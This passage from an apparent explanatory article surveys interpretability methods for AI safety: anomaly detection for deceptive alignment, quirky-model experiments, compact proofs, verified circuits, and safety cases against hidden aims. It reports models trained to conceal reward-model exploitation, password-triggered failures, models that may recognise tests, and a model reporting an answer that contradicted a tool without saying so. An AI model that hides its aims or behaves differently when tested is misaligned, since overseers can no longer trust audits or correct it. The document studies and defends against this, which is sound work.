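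None of these rules requires a unique explanation. The first needs only one explanation in the set to have the right verdict, and all three work equally well if the explanations agree. If the explanations disagree, the choice of rule depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate.

### Flagging the rarest reasons

Christiano's own rule is a version of the first one. He assumes the researcher has found a single explanation made up of many separate reasons but doesn't know which are bad. The researcher does know that the bad reasons together account for at most a small share, ε, of the trusted cases. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of those cases. The detector raises an alarm if any plausibly good set fails to explain the new case.

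Suppose the trusted data consists of 10,000 nights, and the owner has overlooked one night of tampering:

| Why the camera shows a diamond | Nights |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 9,000 |
| A locked door stopped a thief | 900 |
| A guard stopped a thief | 99 |
| Someone tampered with the camera | 1 |

If ε is 0.1%, a plausibly good set can leave out up to 10 nights. It can leave out the tampering but not the guard, so the alarm sounds only for tampering. If ε is 2%, a set can leave out up to 200 nights, so the alarm also sounds falsely for the guard. If ε is 0.005%, a set can't leave out even one night, so the detector misses the tampering.

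When each case has exactly one reason, the rule flags every reason that accounts for no more than ε of the trusted cases. Harmless reasons can also be rare. With 50 such reasons, each accounting for 0.1% of cases, and ε set to 0.1%, the detector would flag 5% of ordinary nights. Christiano gives an extreme example with a billion equally common reasons and an ε of one in a billion, where the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering. He considers such false alarms mild and manageable.

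The rule also depends on how finely the explanation can be divided. If a researcher could leave out individual nights instead of whole reasons, then for any given night, some plausibly good set would omit it, and the alarm would go off every night. Christiano therefore wants the parts of an explanation to behave like the terms of a sum, which a researcher can include or drop but not tailor to particular cases.

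### Harmless reasons that are new

A worse problem arises when nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. A guard stopping a thief is then as new as tampering, so the detector treats them alike. Even complete knowledge of both mechanisms would not help, because both are new. The owner objects only to the tampering, but the trusted data doesn't contain that information.

Christiano suggests adding a second kind of sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a guard stops a thief, the diamond stays in place and causes both sensors to give their normal readings. When a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a reason that doesn't involve the diamond. The detector could therefore trace the two readings back to their nearest common cause. This approach uses more information about the world, but it depends on unsettled details of how explanations work, and ARC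 had mostly set it aside at the time.

False alarms of this kind may matter less when the detector is meant to catch *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so serves some other aim. The developer could send every new kind of case to a human for review. Christiano hopes that such a model's honest answers in training and its later betrayal would have different mechanisms, even if they involve the same parts of the model.

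Whether a model's betrayal counts as having an unusual reason depends on the level of description. "It reports what it believes" covers the model's honest answers but not the betrayal. "It does whatever serves its aim" covers both, so a detector that used this explanation would classify the betrayal as normal. Both explanations could be true, but only a detector that used the first, more detailed one would flag the betrayal.

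### What counts as an explanation

ARC has tried to define "explanation" through *heuristic arguments*, which are weaker than proofs and which later information can overturn. They presume that two quantities are independent until someone points out a connection. Suppose the camera and the pressure plate each report a diamond on 90% of nights. If they were independent, both would report one on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of nights. If both do so on 90%, the extra 9 percentage points need explaining, and the diamond's presence explains them because it affects both sensors.

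In an interview with Filan (2023), Mark Xu, a co-author of ARC's paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, described the hope that a formal theory of heuristic reasoning would lead to a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. An algorithm could then check whether the connections that explain the trusted cases also explain a new one. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into defining explanations, finding them, and checking individual cases against them. It identifies finding explanations as probably the main technical risk, because there is no simple reason to expect this step to be feasible.

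### Telling two mechanisms apart

The third part, checking individual cases, relies on a conjecture. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano considers computations that can produce the same result by two clearly different mechanisms. He asks whether, for each such computation, an efficient algorithm can tell which mechanism produced the result.

His hardest example is the Fermat test for prime numbers, which divides aⁿ by n, for some a smaller than n, and checks whether the remainder is a. If n is prime, it always is. Most other numbers fail for some a, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 561 − 1. So the test gives the same result whether a number passes because it is prime or because of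 a numerical coincidence.

In this case, a better test exists. If n is prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. Since 67 is neither 1 nor 560, 561 is not prime. But Christiano points out that people knew the Fermat test long before they knew better ones, and that there is no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically. Similarly, a model might learn to predict diamonds on camera without anyone being able to find the algorithm that separates real diamonds from faked images.

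He knew of no counterexample to the conjecture, which would be a computation with two clearly distinct mechanisms that no efficient algorithm could tell apart. This is weak evidence for the conjecture, because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to make counterexamples easy to search for. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering.

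If the conjecture is false, some models may have no efficient detector, and understanding those models better would not create one. One of Christiano's alternatives is to make tampering with the sensors harder than protecting the diamond.

### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC has since moved to the more concrete problem of estimating a network's average output from its parameters instead of by running it on many inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this change and states the *matching sampling principle*, which is that every kind of network has a "mechanistic" estimator that, given a short enough explanation of a particular network, is at least as accurate as random sampling in the same amount of computing time.

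ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but an example illustrates the idea. Suppose a network takes 10 binary inputs, which have 1,024 possible combinations. A simple heuristic argument gives an average output of 0, but the network returns 1 on all of the 100 combinations tested. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would estimate 100/1,024, or about 0.1, until it received an explanation of why the other 924 combinations should also produce 1. This is useful for safety because a deceptive model's behaviour on tested inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on others.

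The principle is a conjecture, but ARC has results for special cases. In 2025 it solved the problem for the volume of the region where random half-spaces overlap, and made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) covers multilayer perceptrons with random parameters. For wide networks, its method is more accurate than sampling, in theory and in practice, without running the network. ARC has launched a public contest to improve on the method, with a prize pool of at least $100,000.

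These results are about averages over simple inputs, in networks that have mostly learned nothing. They don't show how to determine why a trained model produced a particular output. Even small trained networks are difficult to explain, and ARC's *AlgZoo* offers models with 8 to 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases for fully explaining neural networks.

Mechanistic anomaly detection itself has advanced much less. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), one ARC researcher's personal account, lists it as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. He writes that nobody has stated the hope behind it as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't begin to say how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

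Christiano, who returned to ARC as its executive director in 2026, gives a similar account in *Returning to ARC*. He still believes that explanations of a model's regularities will help developers train on the causes of good results instead of the appearance of good results. But ARC has not spent much time on this recently, because he expects finding explanations at all to be the harder problem. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

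### Experiments with quirky models

Other researchers have tested a simpler version of the idea that doesn't require explaining how the model works. They treat unusual internal values as a sign that the output was produced for an unusual reason.

Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained "quirky" language models on 12 sets of questions to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. A detector identified the untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance), but it could have done this by detecting the name.

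Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, used more names in the test. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer as well as they could for 16 names like "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb for 16 names like "Bob". The trusted cases were easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test cases were hard questions with 12 other names of each type, so the detectors had to distinguish anomalies from harmless changes. The added names made detection harder on most tasks.

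They compared many detectors, three of which show the pattern:

- **Activations:** measure how isolated a case's activations are compared with those of its nearest trusted neighbours.
- **Effects:** do the same with estimates of how much ablating each attention head would change the model's preference between "Yes" and "No". This comes closer to describing a mechanism.
- **Batch:** look at the activations of all the test cases together, without labels, for directions in which they vary more than the trusted cases do.

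The table gives each detector's AUROC after combining all layers. It omits Llama on three tasks because the model did not learn to treat the two types of name differently on those tasks.

| Task | Mistral: activations | Mistral: effects | Mistral: batch | Llama: activations | Llama: effects | Llama: batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
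| Hemispheres of cities | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.81 | – | – | – |
| Science questions | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | – | – | – |

No detector worked on every task and model. All three worked extremely well on arithmetic, but Llama's behaviour on city populations was almost undetectable even though the model had learned the quirk. The science questions were especially hard because over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted cases and "false" in the test cases.

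*Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that EleutherAI's mechanistic methods did not consistently beat methods that use only activations. The detector based on effects did much better than the one based on activations when the task was judging whether one sentence implies another, but worse on sentiment in Mistral. Combining the two kinds of information did not help.

The batch detector had the best average AUROC for Mistral, at 0.936, compared with 0.791 for Llama. But anomalies were common in the test data, an advantage that an operator would often lack. If only one session in 1,000 were anomalous, the directions in which new sessions varied most might have nothing to do with the anomalies. Even an AUROC of 0.936 may be too low for detecting rare misbehaviour. If the scores of normal and anomalous cases follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with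 that AUROC catches only about 43% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

Some test questions come close to the diamond example because the rule of thumb happens to give the right answer. The model's output is then the same for both types of name, and only the way it gets there should differ. The batch detector's average on these questions was 0.926 for Mistral and 0.806 for Llama, about as good as on the questions where the answers differed. The detectors can therefore find a difference that the output doesn't show. But the activations also contain information about the names in the prompt, so this doesn't prove that the detectors recognised a different way of answering.

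What mattered most was how far apart the two types of case were inside the model. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = (distance between the two average activations)² / total variance of the activations

No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An operator could not calculate the separation in advance, because that requires labelled examples of the anomaly.

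EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* called the results for Llama discouraging because they suggest that a model can develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI then gave this work a lower priority. The results do not refute Christiano's proposal, because none of the detectors checked a new case against an explanation of the trusted ones. For now, Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where little is at stake, and that anyone who wants to rely on one should test it on cases much closer to its intended use.

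## Proving limits on a model's behaviour from an explanation of it

A developer who wants firmer evidence than an anomaly detector can give may try to prove that a model stays within stated limits on every input in a stated set. Such a proof would be the strongest evidence interpretability could contribute to a safety case, because it would cover every input in the set, including those nobody had tested.

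### How an explanation shortens a proof

The simplest way to prove a limit on a model's behaviour is to run the model on every possible input and record the results. This requires no explanation of how the model works. If the input is four tokens from a vocabulary of 64, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, and a small model can process them all in about a minute. But each extra token multiplies the number of inputs by 64, so with 20 tokens there are about 10³⁶, far too many to run.

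An explanation can shorten the proof by showing which inputs the model treats alike, so that the developer can deal with a whole group at once. The following procedure is a general version of one that Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used on small networks:

1. State the property and the set of inputs, such as "the model picks the largest number in every list of four numbers from 0 to 63".
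2. Build a simplified model that does exactly what the explanation describes.
3. Divide the inputs into groups that the simplified model treats alike. For each group, calculate the *margin*, the smallest amount by which the simplified model prefers the right answer to any other.
4. For each group, calculate the most that everything missing from the explanation could change this preference.
5. Count the property as proved wherever the margin is larger than that change.

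Suppose the simplified model scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other on a group of 10,000 inputs. If the parts that the explanation omits can change this margin by at most 3 points, the real model's margin is at least 2 points on all 10,000 inputs, and nobody has to run the real model on any of them to prove it. If the omitted parts could change the margin by 6 points, the proof fails for this group, even if the real model answers every input correctly.

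Step 4 resembles an ablation, but the researcher assumes the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage, rather than replacing them with zeros or averages. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) calls this *pessimal ablation*.

### Compact proofs for models that find the largest number

Gross and colleagues, with funding from ARC, trained 151 transformers from different random seeds to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had a single layer with one attention head and no multilayer perceptrons. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all inputs, although they were trained on less than 2.5% of them.

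The short explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. In the list (30, 31, 30, 30), the 31 receives 3.4/(3.4 + 3) = 53% of the attention, more than the three 30s combined.

The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. Their "cubic" proof works because attention blends the contributions of the numbers in the list. In the list (12, 50, 33, 20), the largest number is 50, and the model makes its prediction at the last number, 20. The other two numbers, 12 and 33, are distractors. For any given wrong answer, one distractor does at least as much harm as the other, so replacing the less harmful one with a copy of the more harmful one cannot help the model. If the model is right on (12, 50, 12, 20), (33, 50, 33, 20) and a few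 similar lists, it must also be right on the original. The proof therefore needs to check at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of largest number, last number and distractor, with a few variants of each.

The "sub-cubic" proofs are even shorter. They put all distractors well below the largest number into one group and assume the worst case for it. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
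|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, separate worst cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, crude limit on one leftover term | 2²¹ (2 million) | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with the length of the list. For models that pick the largest of 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88.4%.

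A random sample is a better way than a proof to estimate average accuracy alone. In a sample of 10,000 four-number lists, the model would make about eight mistakes, which is few enough to conclude with 95% confidence that its accuracy is above 99.8%. But if a model had been trained to give a wrong answer to one particular list, which acts as a password, the sample would have only a 0.06% chance of including that list. The cubic proof identifies specific lists, 95.3% of the total, that it proves the model answers correctly, so none of them can be the password. The developer could then run the model on the remaining 790,000 or so.

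Safety cases usually concern rare failures of this kind. In the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025), Gross pointed out that the proofs treat each group of inputs separately, so a developer can give dangerous groups more weight without changing the method, although the resulting guarantee may be much weaker.

### Bounding what the explanation leaves out

Shorter proofs guarantee less mainly because of small effects that the explanation leaves out. In the calculation that determines where these models attend, the part the explanation describes is about 620 times as large as the next largest part. The other parts hardly matter in practice, but a proof has to show that they are harmless on every input.

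For example, suppose 100 leftover terms each raise or lower a score by 0.01. They typically add up to about 0.1 if their signs are unrelated, but to 1 if the signs are all the same. A model with a margin of 0.5 would almost always give the right answer, but the proof fails because the worst case allows a mistake.

The problem grows when a calculation has several steps. If a proof overstates the error tenfold at each of four steps, the final limit is 10,000 times too large. Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention calculation separately, and their limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel out. If so, better interpretability would not produce a short proof.

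Combining related terms before taking worst cases can recover some of the loss. Suppose a score is the sum of y and (z − y), where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between 0 and 1. The score equals z, so it is never below 0. But a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately uses y = 0 in the first part and y = 10 in the second, so it shows only that the score is at least −10. If the researcher first combines the y terms, they cancel and the lower limit is 0. A version of this method accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table.

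Gross told Filan about projects that retrain networks to suppress the leftover noise, which would make it easier to prove things about the networks. One could instead assume that this noise behaves typically, as in ARC's heuristic arguments, but the result would no longer be a proof.

### Why one valid proof is enough

A proof of this kind can be valid even if the explanation behind it is wrong. Wu and colleagues require their checking program never to return a figure above the model's true accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. A bad explanation omits a lot, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever is omitted, so the guarantee is weak but still true.

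The tiny network has output y = a/2 + b/2 and fires when y exceeds 0.25. A developer who believes that only a matters can write the output as a/2 plus a remainder between 0 and 0.5. When a is 1, y is at least 0.5, so the network must fire. A developer who believes that only b matters can prove in the same way that it fires when b is 1. On the ordinary input x = 1, a and b are both 1, so both developers have proved that the network fires, although their explanations are incompatible. Neither can prove the false claim that switching off the unit they believe matters stops the network from firing, because the remainder alone could be as high as 0.5, which is above the threshold.

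The same rule protects against the hidden unit c, which only a password activates. A proof has to allow c to take any value from 0 to 1, unless the developer can show that c stays at 0 on every input the proof covers. Even with a and b at 0, c could bring y to 0.5, so an attempt to prove that the network is switched off would correctly fail.

An explanation used to prove a limit on a model's behaviour does not need to be unique. If two explanations lead to guarantees of at least 80% and at least 90%, both guarantees are true and the developer can cite the higher one. This is much simpler than anomaly detection, where an operator needs a rule for combining explanations that disagree.

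Wu and colleagues tested rival explanations of small networks trained to combine two rearrangements of a set of objects into one. Two earlier groups had proposed different algorithms for how such networks do this, and Wu and colleagues proposed a third that builds on both. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects, which gives 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs. They used their explanation to prove that 45% of the networks were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. A proof based on one of the earlier explanations gave a guaranteed minimum accuracy of 0% for every network.

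A fourth explanation would not invalidate the guarantees for those networks. A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the researchers may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they turned it into a proof. The new explanation also guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, but when Wu and colleagues examined these, they found that many did depart from the explanation. Interventions had been less revealing, since those that seemed to support the earlier explanation gave similar results on a network for which that explanation could not be true.

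### Circuits that match the model only on samples

Many published circuits have no proven limit on what the rest of the model can do, because researchers usually check faithfulness only on a sample of inputs. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) tested how faithful circuits remain on inputs between the sampled ones.

The experiments used small image classifiers. For each batch of images, the search removed components one at a time as long as the remaining circuit's scores stayed within a set tolerance of the full model's. One version checked the tolerance only on the sampled images, while the other checked it on every possible image within a small distance of a sample. The second version joined the circuit and the model so that both received the same input, then used a verification program to prove that no image in that region could make their scores differ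 by more than the tolerance.

| Dataset | Sample-based circuits that held throughout the region | Size, sample-based | Size, verified | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

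(Sizes are average numbers of neurons for MNIST and of image filters for the others.)

Most of the sample-based circuits failed somewhere in the region, even though it contained only images very close to those used to find them. None of the verified circuits failed there, and they were only slightly larger. The main drawback of verification was that it took longer than the sample-based search, which averaged less than a second.

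Hadad and colleagues also let the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on images in a region, instead of fixing them at zero or an average. Under this test, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with the usual fixed values stayed within the tolerance.

More than one circuit can pass verification. Hadad and colleagues describe a network of six units that always returns its second input. One unit computes the second input directly. Two other units produce the same result when combined, because one computes the first input and the other computes the XOR of both inputs. These two circuits share no units, and each matches the network on every possible input.

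A verified circuit does not guarantee safety by itself. It shows that, within the region, the rest of the model changes the scores by no more than the tolerance. To draw a conclusion about the model's behaviour, the developer must also prove that the circuit prefers a safe output by a large enough margin that changes within the tolerance could not reverse the preference. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit is stable, for both language and image models. Stability makes a circuit more trustworthy as a description, but it puts no limit on the model's outputs.

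### How far the methods reach

The first compact proofs covered models without multilayer perceptrons, which are a large part of ordinary transformers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to a multilayer perceptron in a network that does clock arithmetic and aimed for proofs whose length grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. Researchers still had to write each proof by hand for one kind of model and one task.

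*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it describes several layers with a single set of features. Once researchers have a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, they can apply it to any model for which they can train one. The recipe limits the error layer by layer:

error after this layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

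A layer can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of K. Each layer also adds new error, largely from features that affect one another, because a short proof has to treat each feature separately. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.1, the limit on the total error after ten layers is about 102, so even a good description of each layer can lead to a useless guarantee for the whole model.

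The researchers tried the recipe on a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. They obtained meaningful limits for single multilayer perceptrons but not for the whole model. They then trained crosscoders with a penalty for interactions between features. When they kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer, these crosscoders preserved 63% of the performance achieved with all the features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This should make proofs easier, but the researchers still lack a full treatment of attention and normalisation. They say the procedure cannot yet be applied directly to frontier models.

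Gross told Filan that he had not yet found a fundamental obstacle to scaling up. He also said that the project had begun as an attempt to prove things about models and had become more a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for this purpose, since a better explanation should give a stronger guarantee or a shorter proof. Grading explanations with proofs could also help with scaling. An automated system that searches for explanations could learn to produce plausible but false ones if people graded them. Proofs would discourage this because a false explanation would give only a weak guarantee.

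### Harm is hard to define and real inputs are too many

In all of these experiments, researchers could state exactly what the model should do, such as output the largest number in a list. "Harmful text" has no such precise definition. The same code may be a security test in one setting and an attack in another. A developer could prove that a model never produces certain words, but the model might still convey the same dangerous instructions in different words.

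Size is also a serious obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. Grouping prompts helps only if the model treats huge numbers of them alike in a way someone can describe. Gross and colleagues add that engineers have formally verified very few large software projects, and none comparable to a large transformer.

These objections are convincing against attempts to prove that a general-purpose chatbot is safe, but they are weaker against proofs about limited domains. For example, a model might process a form with 20 fields, each with 64 options, and be able to issue a command to delete an account. "It never issues this command unless the customer has ticked the confirmation box" is a precise claim about roughly 10³⁶ possible forms. Nobody could test them all, but a proof might cover them. If the form had only four fields, the developer could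 run the model on every possible form and would not need an explanation. Proofs based on explanations are therefore most useful for domains that are too large to test completely but regular enough to divide into groups.

The developer also has to keep other inputs out. If the form has a free-text box, the proof won't cover most of the inputs the model may receive.

Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly. A valid proof avoids one such failure, because gaps in the explanation only weaken the guarantee. But it does not protect against harm if the developer has misunderstood what would be harmful or which inputs the model will receive. Anyone assessing a proof should therefore check the stated property and the set of inputs as closely as the mathematics.

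The mathematics can have gaps as well. The assessor should check that the developer bounded the unexplained part by its worst case, not by its average or its largest value in a sample. Gross and colleagues proved their general theorems by hand, without a proof assistant. They also assumed exact arithmetic and left the rounding that computers do after each operation to future work. Rounding errors are tiny in a model with one layer, but a proof about a deep network would have to include them in the unexplained part.

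## Arguing in a safety case that a model has no hidden dangerous aim

Nobody can yet prove that a general-purpose model is safe, so a developer releasing one has to argue from weaker evidence. It is especially hard to argue that the model has no hidden dangerous aim, meaning a goal it conceals from its testers that could lead it to do serious harm. Interpretability seems well suited to this problem because disguising internal computations may be harder for a deceptive model than telling testers what they want to hear.

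### The parts of the argument

A safety case has a top claim, sub-claims that together support it, and evidence for each sub-claim. It also has to address *rebuttals*, reasons why the evidence might be misleading. The top claim has to specify the use and the setting, for example "This model will not cause a catastrophe if our staff use it for coding under our present monitoring".

In 2024, Roger Grosse of Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases for models capable of sabotage, one of which relied on interpretability. He said that none fully succeeded. *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform* describes how the interpretability sketch would work. The developer finds "features of high concern" inside the model, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan. If these features activate more than a handful of times in use, the developer withdraws the model and returns to a weaker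 one.

Goldowsky-Dill asks how anyone would find such features. Automated methods usually label a feature from examples that activate it, but a feature of high concern should almost never activate on ordinary text. The sketch also depends on the exclusion claim that the model cannot commit sabotage without activating one of the listed features.

In 2024, other researchers outlined arguments that a model is unable to scheme, that it could not do serious harm if it did, or that safeguards would stop it. The hope was that a safety case could make separate arguments about capability, alignment and control. Bowman (2025) reports in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that this did not work for Claude Opus 4, because current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring. The resulting risk report took six months and ran to 60 pages. Anthropic's pilot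 report supports its claim about dangerous goals with an alignment audit and monitoring, and considers whether deception could have distorted the results.

Anthropic's risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar structure. Its top claim is that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. Four general claims support this. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assesses each one in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

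| Anthropic's claim | A rebuttal from METR | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Training is unlikely to have produced dangerous, coherent aims | Opus 4.6 may differ too much from its predecessor to share its good record | Agree |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such aims | It missed some minor misaligned behaviour | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such aims from the assessment | It may recognise that the tests are artificial | Uncertain |
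| Limits on secret reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under current safeguards | The main evidence on its abilities is a small staff survey | Agree |

The assessment in the second row included interpretability. But that row has little value without the third, because an assessment that could not detect a hidden aim would also find no evidence of one. METR agreed with the top claim, but was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A developer making the case before release does not have that evidence.

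### How much a clean audit should change one's mind

To test how well auditors can detect a hidden aim, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to secretly exploit errors in *reward models*, the models that score a language model's answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two stages of this training. The researchers first trained the model on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. They then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

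Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find it.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden dangerous aim, and that an audit would find it 75% of the time. Among 10,000 such models, 500 would have a hidden aim. The audit would find it in 375 of them and miss it in 125. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the other 9,500 models also pass, so 125 of the 9,625 models that pass have a hidden aim, or 1.3%. In general, if the prior probability is p and the detection rate is d, then

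probability after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

| Detection rate | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean audit, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 15% | 4.3% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 75% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 0.05% |

To bring the probability down to 0.1%, the audit would need to find about 98% of hidden aims.

Three successes in four attempts give only a rough estimate of the true detection rate. Even if the teams were a random sample of auditors with equal access, the 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%, so an audit that finds nothing could leave the probability of a hidden aim anywhere from 4.1% down to 0.03%. Testing more teams would narrow this range, but only for this aim in this model.

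Aims that nobody planted are a bigger problem. The researchers gave their model an aim that its training documents described in words, and that aim produced dozens of odd habits for auditors to notice. An aim that arose by accident might come with no written description and no odd habits. Developers also have no list of real hidden aims to test their audits on, because they only know about those that someone has found.

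Suppose half of all accidental aims resemble planted ones, and that the audit finds these 75% of the time but never finds the rest. The overall detection rate is then 37.5%, and a clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden aim from 5% to only 3.2%. Repeating the audit could not bring it below 2.6%, because the aims this audit cannot detect would remain. To go lower, the developer would need a different way to look for hidden aims.

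### Translating activations into text

One newer way to look is to have a language model describe another model's activations in words. A *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA) does this with two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The other reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. They measure success as

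share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the activations)

This share is 0 if the second copy always returns the average activation and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. The copies first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the share to between 0.3 and 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't require the descriptions to be true. The two copies could in principle develop a private code, but paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. False statements are a bigger problem. Given a text about Korean history, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. The researchers found that statements about general themes are more reliable than specific details, and that a statement is more likely to be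 true if it recurs at several nearby tokens. They could check this only for statements about the text, because nobody has a record of the model's reasoning to check the other statements against.

They therefore use NLAs to generate hypotheses, which they test by other means. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the correct answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's description suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance. A separate analysis of how internal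 features contributed to the answer supported this.

The researchers also used NLAs to audit the model with the planted aim. An AI agent investigated the model with various tools, and succeeded if it found the single motive behind the model's odd habits. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

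This is a clear improvement but still far below the 75% in the example above. If a single agent with a 15% success rate finds nothing, the probability of a hidden aim falls only from 5% to 4.3%. Running many agents could help, since twenty independent attempts with a 12% success rate would include at least one success 92% of the time. But the attempts may all fail for the same reason, and the developer would also have to recognise the one correct report among 20.

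The success rate might be even lower for an unknown aim. The researchers trained this NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual habits but did not mention reward models. An auditor who did not know what to look for would not know which layer to choose, and training an NLA is expensive.

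An NLA also does not always help. When the agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, they often found the invented Oxford study almost immediately, and the NLA added no benefit. The NLA did help when they could search all the training data and mostly looked in the later stages.

### Testing a model that knows it is being tested

METR's main doubt was that Opus 4.6 might behave well because it recognises tests. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without saying so. To look for unspoken suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response as "aware" if the NLA's description of any of those tokens referred to an evaluation.

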